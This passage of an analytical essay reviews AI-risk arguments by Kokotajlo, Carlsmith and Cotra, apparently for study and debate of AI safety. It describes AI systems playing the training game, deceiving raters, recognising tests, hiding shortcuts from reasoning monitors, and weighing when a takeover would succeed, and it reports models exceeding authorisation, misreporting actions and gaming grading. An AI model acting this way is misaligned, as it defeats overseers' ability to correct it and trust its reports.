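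Kokotajlo said that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, to avoid the conclusion that the point has already passed. But if influence falls by 20 per cent every year, people will always be 10.3 years away from losing nine-tenths of what they have at the time. Someone calculating the date in 2030 would get 2040, but by 2035 the answer would have moved to 2045. To get a fixed date, they would have to measure from the same year each time.

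The problem mostly disappears if influence drops suddenly. Suppose people lose 5 per cent of their remaining influence each year for six years, then 90 per cent in the seventh. In that last year they go from about 74 per cent of their original influence to about 7 per cent, crossing the 50, 25 and 10 per cent thresholds together. Someone who started measuring in the third year would also find the sharp drop in the seventh. So the idea of a date is useful if Kokotajlo is right that some events, such as several developers releasing unaligned AGIs, would destroy most of people's influence at once, but it is much less useful for a slow decline in public debate.

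The date also depends on whose influence is being considered. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* describes influence as spread over many decisions, some more important or easier to affect than others. How easily someone can affect a decision depends partly on how many steps they are from the US President. A researcher nobody listens to may have passed the point of no return while the President has not. Kokotajlo accepts that his definition is relative to some "we", so it is risky to read his date as the date for humanity.

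Kokotajlo evidently thinks people still have influence worth using. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he proposes replacing the race to superintelligence with about a decade of slower, more transparent development.

### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) offers a less arbitrary way to choose the threshold. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to it. When organised crime takes over a city, for example, the criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which gives them more power to weaken the city further.

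The essay divides the ability to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together). Persuasion tools would mainly damage reasoning and coordination. An industry that uses its profits to resist regulation, and grows richer because it succeeds, would also fit the pattern. Kokotajlo's contained AGI scenario fits less well, because the rivals arrive before anyone has a solution and don't need to weaken anybody's ability to respond.

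Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt place the critical threshold at the point where people still have considerable power, but too little to contain the problem. A member of a cult passes it when they become too isolated and dependent to leave. A failing firm passes it when it has lost so many key employees that it cannot preserve a healthy culture. A country at war passes it when it has lost so much industry that it cannot make weapons, which may happen well before the enemy occupies it.

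Suppose people start with 100 units of power and lose 10 per cent of it a year, while the power needed to contain AI starts at 20 units and grows by 30 per cent a year. After about four years and five months, the power needed equals the 63 units people still have, and from then on they cannot catch up without outside help. Here the threshold comes from the size of the problem, much as the commenter's ball becomes unstoppable when its momentum exceeds what the net can hold.

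This is a better definition in principle, but probably no easier to use. Nobody knows how much power it would take to contain a future AI, and Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt say that people usually can't pinpoint when they pass the threshold. A single spiral can also have several thresholds. In a pandemic, people may first lose the ability to limit the spread, then suffer a permanent economic setback, and later lose key institutions or die out.

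The evidence is also thin. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no "tight argument" that most existential risks would work like this, and their examples don't show how often cities, firms or countries recover from similar trouble. But some of those recoveries depend on outsiders, such as a cult member's family or an occupied country's allies, and humanity as a whole has nobody to rescue it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to the economy, culture and states.

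### No required level of AI ability

Yudkowsky and Christiano both tie the critical stage to what AIs could do, alone or together. Developers can try to measure this, for example by testing whether a model can escape from a closed environment. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return only as the time when action stops helping. The AI responsible could be a superhuman AGI or a persuasion tool that is poor at everything else, so a developer can't tell from a model's test results alone whether the point is near. The developer would also need to know how far behind its rivals are and whether governments would listen to a warning.

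The point of no return can therefore come before the first critical try. Persuasion tools could ruin public debate before anyone has built an AI whose failure would be irreversible. People would still face the critical try later, but they would have lost the chance to prepare for it.

People who pass the point of no return might still avoid catastrophe by luck, because losing the ability to reduce a risk doesn't make the disaster certain. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent when people lose their influence, it may stay at 30 per cent. Kokotajlo's "game over" is fair in the contained AGI scenario, because he stipulates that the rivals' systems will be unaligned and that nobody can oppose them. In the persuasion tools scenario, the AIs that people eventually build might turn out to be aligned anyway.

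## Carlsmith: failure of correction as a premise in a six-step argument

Kokotajlo asks when people lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe. Carlsmith, in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks about a later stage, whether people could still stop AI systems that had already started taking power nobody meant them to have and had done enormous damage. He makes failure to stop them one premise in a six-step argument and gives it a probability, so readers can work out how much of the danger depends on correction failing.

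### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. They need not be good at everything. A system that was good only at hacking and copying itself could still be very dangerous.

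Carlsmith estimates the chance that, by 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, which roughly means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives each of the six premises a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, then multiplies all six to get the total.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
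| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
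| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Correction matters most between premises 4 and 5. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about 16 trillion. AI systems could therefore meet premise 4 while doing far less damage than the pandemic and without coming close to taking over the world. Carlsmith puts premise 5 at only 40 per cent because he thinks people might still correct the problem at that stage.

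But Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before any trillion-dollar one, so premise 4 can only be true if people have already failed to respond to them well enough.

### Trial and error with something that spreads

Carlsmith thinks a capable AI that seeks power is more like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory than like a bridge that collapses. The damage from a collapsed bridge is limited and stays where it is, so engineers can learn from it. An escaped virus spreads and gets harder to contain, and the AI could similarly copy itself and use whatever power it gains to get more. A bridge need not withstand a nuclear attack, but a building that stores a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should, because with that much at stake such an attack is not unlikely enough to ignore. He finds the safety record of high-security laboratories and nuclear facilities far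 from comforting.

This is a gradual version of Yudkowsky's argument. Errors do more damage as AI systems become more capable, so people have less and less room for trial and error, but no single release has to be the critical one.

The comparison with a virus is imperfect. Unlike a virus, an AI could pretend to be harmless so that somebody will release it, but it could also be deterred, because an AI that expects to get caught has a reason to behave. Carlsmith also notes that any one deployment matters less if each system can do only limited harm. Even so, if each of a thousand deployments independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

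### When a warning is not enough

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a dramatic takeoff. He thinks that if nearly all of the most capable AI systems sought power in misaligned ways while also driving most scientific, technological and economic growth, people would be in a "tenuous" position no matter how fast AI had progressed.

Garfinkel expected gradual progress to give people plenty of warning of a real problem. Carlsmith agrees that warning shots are likely, but he thinks relying on them is too optimistic.

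People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. As Christiano also feared, a fix may change only the behaviour people can see. An AI penalised for lying during training might even learn which lies people can detect.

Carlsmith quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's account of an experiment in which something similar happened without any cunning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and carry on outside it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to perform the actions that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them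 still passed the test.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem at Google, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it had improved more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

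The run supports Carlsmith's claim that a penalty can hide a problem, and it shows that developers can cause this by accident. However, taking a shortcut is different from seeking power. Google could also count the unmentioned shortcuts, so it had some other way to find them. Carlsmith worries about an AI that could evade those checks too. In tests designed to tempt it, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

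More capable systems may also show fewer warning signs, whether or not they are better aligned, because they can better predict what people will notice. A fall in incidents could mean that repairs have worked or that the AI has become more careful to avoid notice. People might even conclude that early systems failed because they weren't intelligent enough, and that further progress had solved the problem.

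Carlsmith adds in a footnote that AIs might seek power openly for hardly any time. Understanding why power is useful may take much the same ability as understanding what happens to an AI that gets caught. An AI that learns both at about the same time may never go through a stage of seeking power clumsily, even if its general ability grows gradually.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related objection when he reviewed the report. An AI can serve as a serious warning only if it is able to do great damage but is still weak enough for people to stop. He thinks only a narrow range of ability meets both conditions, and he doubts that people would respond adequately even to such a warning.

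Whether a narrow band is a problem depends on how quickly AI passes through it. Suppose an AI can do great damage once its ability reaches 100 on some scale, and people can no longer stop it at 150. If ability grows by 10 per cent a year, AI will take a little over four years to get from 100 to 150. If it grows by 10 per cent a month, AI will take a little over four months, even though progress is smooth in both cases. But better defences could raise the upper limit, and AI could help build them. If the limit rises by 5 per cent a year while ability grows by 10 per cent a year, AI will take almost nine years to reach it.

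Tests of one recent model showed more warning signs than tests of its predecessor. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its actions properly.

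OpenAI had expected the model to be better at working without human help, so greater ability did not make these failures harder to see. This is weak evidence against Carlsmith's prediction, at least for today's models, because the results leave out any failures that went undetected in testing.

### Why some developers may go ahead anyway

Companies usually have good reasons not to release a dangerous product. Carlsmith notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He therefore doesn't expect developers to deploy AI systems that obviously fail to do what they want. He is more worried about systems that are extremely useful and behave well in tests.

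Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and invent clean energy technology in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if that got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, it would be hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic, or while a rival country was using its own chimpanzees to plan a war. Each use might seem reasonable, but together these uses would give the chimpanzees more and more chances to take power.

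Carlsmith thinks all the reasonably cautious developers may at some point know that existing AI agents will seek power in some realistic circumstances. Other developers might deploy these agents anyway, because they think the risk is lower or want the profit. The cautious developers would then have to deploy them too or fall behind.

Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem still isn't solved. An anonymous reviewer objected that far more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than can build advanced AI. Carlsmith also concedes that harm from AI might happen faster and be easier to trace to whoever caused it. Both differences should make AI easier to control, as long as few developers can build the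 most dangerous systems.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a more useful model. But OpenAI may not have lost much in the short term. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

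The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Carlsmith's argument depends mostly on the least cautious developers, and OpenAI's decision to scrap the release is weak evidence of what they would do.

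### Many AI systems competing for power

Premise 5 could be true without a single AI ruling the world. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules it now, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with people. Many AI systems of similar ability could likewise compete and cooperate with one another while people lost control to them as a group.

The AI systems would still have to get power first, and Carlsmith lists many possible obstacles. An AI trying to become more capable may need a lot of computing hardware, and factories that make chips cost billions of dollars. Hacking works only if it gets past the defences in place at the time. Scientific research and manufacturing need laboratories and other infrastructure that people are likely to notice. An AI that outperforms any individual person may still lose to a large organisation, especially one that has the help of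 aligned AI.

An AI could get around some of these obstacles. It could pay, deceive or blackmail people to get their help, or take over factories and weapons that are already automated. Copies of the same AI might also coordinate much better than human groups do.

One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, thought correction would be relatively easy. He expected many competing AI systems, good cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from AI itself, and he gave the fifth premise a probability of only 20 per cent. But he made exceptions for explosive self-improvement and for many AI systems deceiving people in the same way over a long period. The second exception is close to Christiano's correlated failure, so the two may disagree mainly about how likely it is that so many systems would share the same hidden flaw.

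Like Christiano, Carlsmith thinks AI systems could behave well until other failures have disrupted society enough to make seizing power worth the risk.

People might also decide that correction would do too much damage. If an AI had hidden enough copies of itself, removing them all might require shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might instead let the AI keep some of its power and try to confine it. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts that such a compromise would last. An AI with long-term goals would have reasons to keep gaining power, and living alongside people would give it more chances to do so. If it did, the point of no return would be the last time when people could remove it without doing more damage than they would accept.

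### How society could correct itself, and how this could fail

After a serious incident, people can do much more than fix the system that caused it. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or even agree to ban some kinds of automated system. Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough to avert catastrophe. He gives examples of restraint that he thinks a simple look at incentives would not have predicted. The United States cut back on nuclear power after a few well-known accidents, probably more than was sensible. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. People have avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

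The US government has shown that it can take AI models out of use quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The withdrawal began on 12 June and ended on 1 July.

That is a real power to correct AI developers, which a purely voluntary system would lack. But Anthropic can switch off access to its models because it runs them as a service. A government could not recall a model in the same way once people around the world had downloaded it. The models were also unavailable for less than three weeks. Keeping them out of use for years would be much harder, especially if hospitals or armies had come to depend on them.

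Carlsmith thinks corrective measures could fail even if AI progresses gradually. If nobody has found a way to align more capable systems, people may watch each incident turn out worse than the last. Safe methods may also be expensive or produce less capable AI, a disadvantage researchers call an alignment tax. People trying to correct a misaligned AI might then have to fight it with weaker systems.

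Faster progress makes all of this harder because it leaves less time to learn from incidents and makes a short lead more valuable. A developer six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' if AI ability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months.

Carlsmith thinks people would have to deal with at least one of the failures' basic causes to stop them from recurring. They could make aligned AI easier to build, weaken the incentives to deploy risky systems, or reduce the number of developers in a position to take the risk. He would not be surprised if this proved difficult.

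### How much depends on the fifth premise

The total is proportional to the probability of premise 5. The last column below shows the result of taking the first two premises for granted, which is much more tempting now than it was in 2021.

| Probability of premise 5 | Total with Carlsmith's other figures | Total if premises 1 and 2 are certain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
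| 80% | 10.3% | 19.8% |

Even if correction were certain to fail, Carlsmith's other estimates would give an overall probability of only 12.8 per cent, because he thinks there is a good chance that people never have to correct trillion-dollar failures.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. To get there by changing the fifth premise alone, he would have had to raise its probability from 40 to at least 78 per cent. But the note he added to the report gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had become more pessimistic about correction.

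These figures are all rough. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

Twelve people reviewed the report, and eleven of them gave their own probability for premise 5. Seven of those probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's. The table compares some of the reviewers' figures, including those of the forecaster Eli Lifland and the philosopher David Wallace.

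| | Premise 4: failures cost over $1 trillion | Premise 5: disempowerment follows | Both | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |

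The probability someone gives the fifth premise can be misleading on its own. The anonymous reviewer put it at 90 per cent, but was optimistic that warning shots and feedback would prevent trillion-dollar failures in the first place. Multiplying the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 better shows how much someone trusts correction overall, and by that measure the reviewer was more hopeful than Carlsmith.

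Someone can also reach a low total while doubting that correction would work. Wallace thought correction would probably fail, but he gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070. Garfinkel's figure for the fifth premise was only ten points below Carlsmith's. His total was much lower mainly because he gave premise 1 a 30 per cent chance and premise 3 only 15 per cent. He thought it might be easy to train AI systems not to seek power, which would leave much less to correct.

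Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that splitting the argument into stages made the danger look too small. People hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100 per cent, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. They may also forget how bad things must already be if all the earlier premises are true. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44 per cent, well below his overall estimate of 65 per cent.

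Soares thought the argument should instead treat survival as the outcome that requires several things to go right. His own estimate of the risk was at least 77 per cent. Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried versions with fewer premises, or with premises about things going well, and still got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

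### Thorstad's doubt about how much power AI systems would seek

David Thorstad, a philosopher who also reviewed the report, was by far the most sceptical. He gave the fifth premise a probability of 0.5 per cent and the third only 0.1 per cent, for a total of 0.00002 per cent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out his objection in full. Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad distinguishes three versions of this claim:

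- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith needs the last version and that evidence for the other two does not establish it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

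Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes give AI systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, an AI that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he thinks many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can easily explain why collecting the keys misses the point. He asked GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. He also argues that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not establish the strong claim.

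The GPT-4o example shows that a model can understand what people want. Carlsmith had already argued that this was not the main difficulty, because an AI could fully understand people's goals without sharing them. GPT-6.1 Astra could presumably have explained why it should stay within its authorised tasks, but it was still worse at staying within them than its predecessor. Thorstad can reply that he expects some misbehaviour on this scale, and that it is far less serious than trying to disempower humanity.

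His strong claim may also be stronger than premise 5 requires, because Carlsmith is concerned with the combined effect of many AI systems. If a million of them each refused to give up control of one company or government office, people could lose most of their power even though no AI wanted to rule the world. Still, each AI would have to keep resisting when people tried to take that control back, and Thorstad's argument gives some reason to doubt that most of them would.

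## Cotra: AI research agents trained with human feedback and deployed at scale

Thorstad doubts that AI systems would want enough power to disempower humanity. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) describes how ordinary training could give them a reason to take that much power. She defines transformative AI as AI that sets off an explosion in scientific and technological research and so brings about a very different world. She argues that if companies race to build it by the most straightforward method and take only obvious precautions, an AI takeover is more likely than not.

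In Cotra's story, the AI looks safe throughout its training and for some time after its release, although it deceives people whenever that earns it a better score. People lose control of it because they have it do research they can't follow.

### Magma and Alex

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains one large neural network, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex sees an image of the screen and presses keys. It can write code, design chips, talk to colleagues and train other AI models.

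Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in large amounts of text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it to score higher. Some scores come from automatic measures, such as how fast a program runs. Many come from people, who judge whether an answer seems true or a business idea sounds promising. They can also punish bad conduct, for example by giving Alex a much lower score for winning a game by cheating than for losing it honestly. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks". She chose it because a company with enough money and computing power could have tried it in 2022 without inventing anything fundamentally new.

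By the end of training, Alex knows that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it and what its raters like, which Cotra calls situational awareness. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Magma could hardly keep this knowledge from Alex, because it wants Alex to do machine-learning research, which requires knowing how people train and grade models.

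### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

Cotra makes three main assumptions:

- Magma races forward. It goes on making its models more powerful even once they could defeat all of humanity if they tried.
- The training method scales. Larger models trained on harder tasks eventually do advanced research by themselves.
- Magma makes only a "naive" safety effort. It works hard on everyday safety but takes only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

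Cotra's argument needs all three assumptions. If the method doesn't scale, Alex never becomes dangerous, and if Magma stops early or finds a better way to train Alex, the story may end well. She considers the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two, without claiming they are true, to find out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, so her conclusion is not a forecast. In the comments on *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25 per cent, so she evidently thought companies had a fair chance of doing better than Magma.

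Even a naive safety effort involves a lot of work. Magma's researchers look for bad behaviour, change the ratings or the training tasks to get rid of it, then test whether it has gone. Cotra expects this to fix nearly all everyday problems, such as prejudiced answers or an AI that deletes a customer's code. Eventually, none of Magma's tests shows Alex doing anything deceitful or harmful. A company that cared about safety in general, but had never thought much about an AI takeover, would probably feel justified in releasing Alex.

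Her other simplifications matter less. In her story, Magma trains Alex in a single enormous run, keeps it in the laboratory until training is finished, and releases it into a world that AI has not yet changed much. Cotra expected slower progress and more specialised models, with companies continuing to train models while using them and no clear line between one model and the next. She told the simplified story because it is easier to explain, and she thinks most of the argument still applies to the future she expected.

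### Why ratings reward more than honesty

Magma wants to reward Alex for being honest, but its raters can only reward what looks honest to them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get a better score by keeping quiet. Modern raters presumably have mistaken beliefs too, as well as ordinary human weaknesses. Alex could score well by flattering them, or by making Magma's supply chain more efficient day to day but more fragile in a rare shortage.

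The highest-scoring strategy is what Cotra calls "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the raters, and knowingly ignores what they want whenever this earns a higher score. On most tasks it does the job well. Suppose Alex completes a million tasks, and in a thousand of them it could raise its score with a lie that nobody would detect. A model that lies only in those thousand will outscore one that never lies, although 99.9 per cent of their work is identical. If Magma removed every such opportunity, the two models would only tie, and to do so it would have to find opportunities that depend on things Alex knows and people don't.

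*OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts how OpenAI trained its GPT-4o model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. These ratings rewarded flattery, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI had to withdraw an update. But the flattery was obvious, and a model can learn to flatter without understanding that its developer would object. Cotra's argument concerns a model that does understand this and can hide what it is doing.

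She also considers several simple fixes. She expects each one to improve Alex's behaviour, but thinks Alex could still find ways to gain from deceit:

| Fix | What Alex could still do |
|---|---|
| Hire wiser and better-informed raters | Assume that the best raters Magma can afford are always watching, and deceive them where even they are mistaken |
| Make Alex justify its actions | Give the most persuasive argument, which may not be the most accurate one in fields where proof is difficult |
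| Tell Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would | Act as ordinary people imagine such a person would |
| Vary the tasks and the raters | Guess from small clues who will rate the work, and use tricks that work on nearly everyone |
| Stage opportunities to cheat, and penalise Alex for taking them | Cheat only when Magma could not have staged the opportunity, such as by using a security flaw that no person knows about |

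### What Alex learns from getting caught

Suppose Magma catches Alex in a lie, gives it a large penalty, and goes back through old records to penalise similar lies. Christiano found it very unclear whether punishing an AI would teach it to behave or only to escape punishment. Cotra expects Alex to learn only to escape punishment, because it can then keep benefiting from lies that nobody will discover.

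Peter McCluskey, a commenter, objected that companies would find it easier to train a short-sighted AI than one that cares about the distant future. This would make a takeover less likely, because a takeover might require patience. Cotra replied that companies will want to revise old scores as they learn how well a plan worked. If Magma can change a score months later, training will favour actions that still look good by then. Even if each task lasted only an hour, Alex would have a reason to care about what people discover long afterwards. Shulman added that an AI might even worry that other AIs could take over without its help and then punish it by lowering its old scores.

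Both lessons would produce the same results in the laboratory. Researchers would find bad behaviour in weaker models, train it out, and gradually stop finding any. A researcher might initially think Alex is equally likely to be honest or playing the training game. If each test has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a model that plays the game, and Alex passes ten independent tests, the researcher should lower the probability that it is playing the game from 50 to about 10 per cent. But if Alex can recognise every test, it will pass all ten whether or not it is honest, and the researcher should leave the probability at 50 per cent.

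The most informative test would be to give Alex a real chance to take over, which nobody can do safely. Magma could fake such a chance, but Alex might wait for a sign that is too hard to fake. Christiano's example was somebody having factored an extremely large number.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

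### How the ratings lose their hold

Once Alex has passed the tests, Magma sets hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work on research, each thinking many times faster than a person. The copies design better chips, earn money that Magma spends on more hardware, and find ways to improve themselves. Soon there are more and better copies, and they fit decades of innovation into months.

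Magma's staff keep rating the work, but they no longer understand it. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened from then to 2022. They can't judge how many widgets a factory should make this quarter, so they look at whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. People in Christiano's Part I also rely on crude measures that AI systems can manipulate, but this happens across a whole society, while in Cotra's scenario it happens first inside one company.

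Alex now has many more ways to raise its score. It can show the staff fake records of what its copies have been doing, or threaten the people who enter the scores. It can also seize the computers that store the scores and give itself the maximum permanently. People would never give it the maximum every time, because the training only works if better performance can still earn a higher score.

Whether it should try depends on its chance of success. Let *C* be the score Alex expects if it goes on cooperating, *M* the score it expects after a successful takeover, and *F* the score it expects after a failed one. If an attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, it pays when *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*, which means that *p* must be greater than (*C* − *F*)/(*M* − *F*). With *C* at 80 and *M* at 100, the threshold depends on the penalty for failure as follows:

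| Score after a failed attempt | Chance of success above which an attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| −100 | 90% |
| −1,900 | 99% |

Heavier penalties for failed attempts make Alex wait until it is more likely to succeed, and it may never act if people keep its chance of success low. But if that chance keeps rising towards certainty, it will eventually be high enough for Alex to act despite the penalty. This is why Cotra thinks penalising failed attempts would probably make Alex more patient and leave researchers with fewer warning signs.

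In the laboratory, Alex has almost no chance of taking control, because Magma can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. The chance rises after release, as copies of Alex multiply, write almost all the code for Magma's data centre and do more and more work that nobody can check. Correction fails once Alex could take control before people knew what it was planning. Magma can then no longer deter it by threatening a later penalty, because nobody would be able to impose one.

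Alex's goals may be exactly the same on its last day in the laboratory as on the day it takes over. Its abilities grow in between because of the research Magma has given it to do, and the story doesn't require any sudden leap. Alex has correctly learned from its training to get high scores in all sorts of situations, and it does so in a new one. A better model would do this more reliably, so Cotra expects the risk to get worse as models improve, unlike most everyday safety problems.

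Magma could still shut Alex down after an early attempt. Cotra thinks this would be a large sacrifice unless the company had a long lead, because a rival would probably release a similar, perhaps more dangerous, system.

### The same argument in a gradual takeoff

Magma's Alex starts work in a world where research still moves at roughly today's pace, so the change is abrupt. Cotra considers a "softer" takeoff more plausible. In this version, Alex's somewhat weaker predecessors have automated parts of research, and technology is already advancing quickly when a model of Alex's ability arrives. She isn't convinced this is much safer. People would have had more practice, but they might be relying on work they didn't fully understand. And if companies trained their models continually on the job, there might be no release date on which somebody had to decide whether the model was safe.

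Gradual progress would also give people AI systems almost as intelligent as Alex, which they could use to supervise it. Cotra calls this the most important possible exception to her argument. But she thinks turning the idea into a workable plan is far from easy, and she doesn't know how much time people would have before the models became too capable to control. The supervisors could also have the same flaw as Alex if companies trained them the same way.

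AI companies now look more like this softer version. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold.

### Whether training could produce real honesty

Some researchers told Cotra that honesty might come more naturally to a model than deceit because, like people, it might find an elaborate lie tiring to keep up. She replied that people still lie when they have a lot to gain, as undercover agents do, and that Alex would regularly be in situations where it would gain from lying.

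Others suggested that Alex might pick up good values early. Children learn not to steal at an age when they would easily get caught, and most grow up to be adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts this for two reasons. Many other habits, such as curiosity, would also have helped Alex score well early on, so there is no particular reason to expect honesty to be the one that lasts, especially if dropping it would keep earning Alex more reward. And by the time people start rating Alex, it will already have read a great deal about how reinforcement learning works, so it won't be much like a child.

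A commenter called Not Relevant argued that Alex's early habits might last, because if it already had reliable ways of doing what people wanted, thinking about the score itself would hardly help. Cotra disagreed because she thinks that in almost every complex task, a model could do a little better by covering up a small flaw or telling the raters what they want to hear. Not Relevant found this "pretty convincing" but still wondered whether the pursuit of reward would replace Alex's other motives or only add to them.

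Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, pointed out that because training changes a model in small steps, training might settle on an honest model that is easy to reach, even if a deceptive one would score higher. In reply, dsj described how a model could get past this obstacle, much like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that waits until it can hide everything. Alex would choose not to deceive people while it expected to get caught. Its understanding of people would keep improving, because this also helps it explain science to them, until it concluded that deception would succeed. This explains how a model that already seeks reward could become deceptive, but not why training would produce such a model.

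In 2022 neither side could settle this by experiment. Cotra admitted that she couldn't easily describe a realistic experiment that would change her mind much, because existing models weren't capable of playing the training game. She compared researchers to aliens who expect a human spaceship in ten years and have only mice to study. Shiroe, another commenter, despaired at this and saw it as a gulf between AI safety and the rest of machine learning, which relies on experimental results. Cotra did say she would be reassured if researchers could repeatedly predict particular ways in which training would fail to find the behaviour that scores best.

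### Whether a model that seeks reward would seek control

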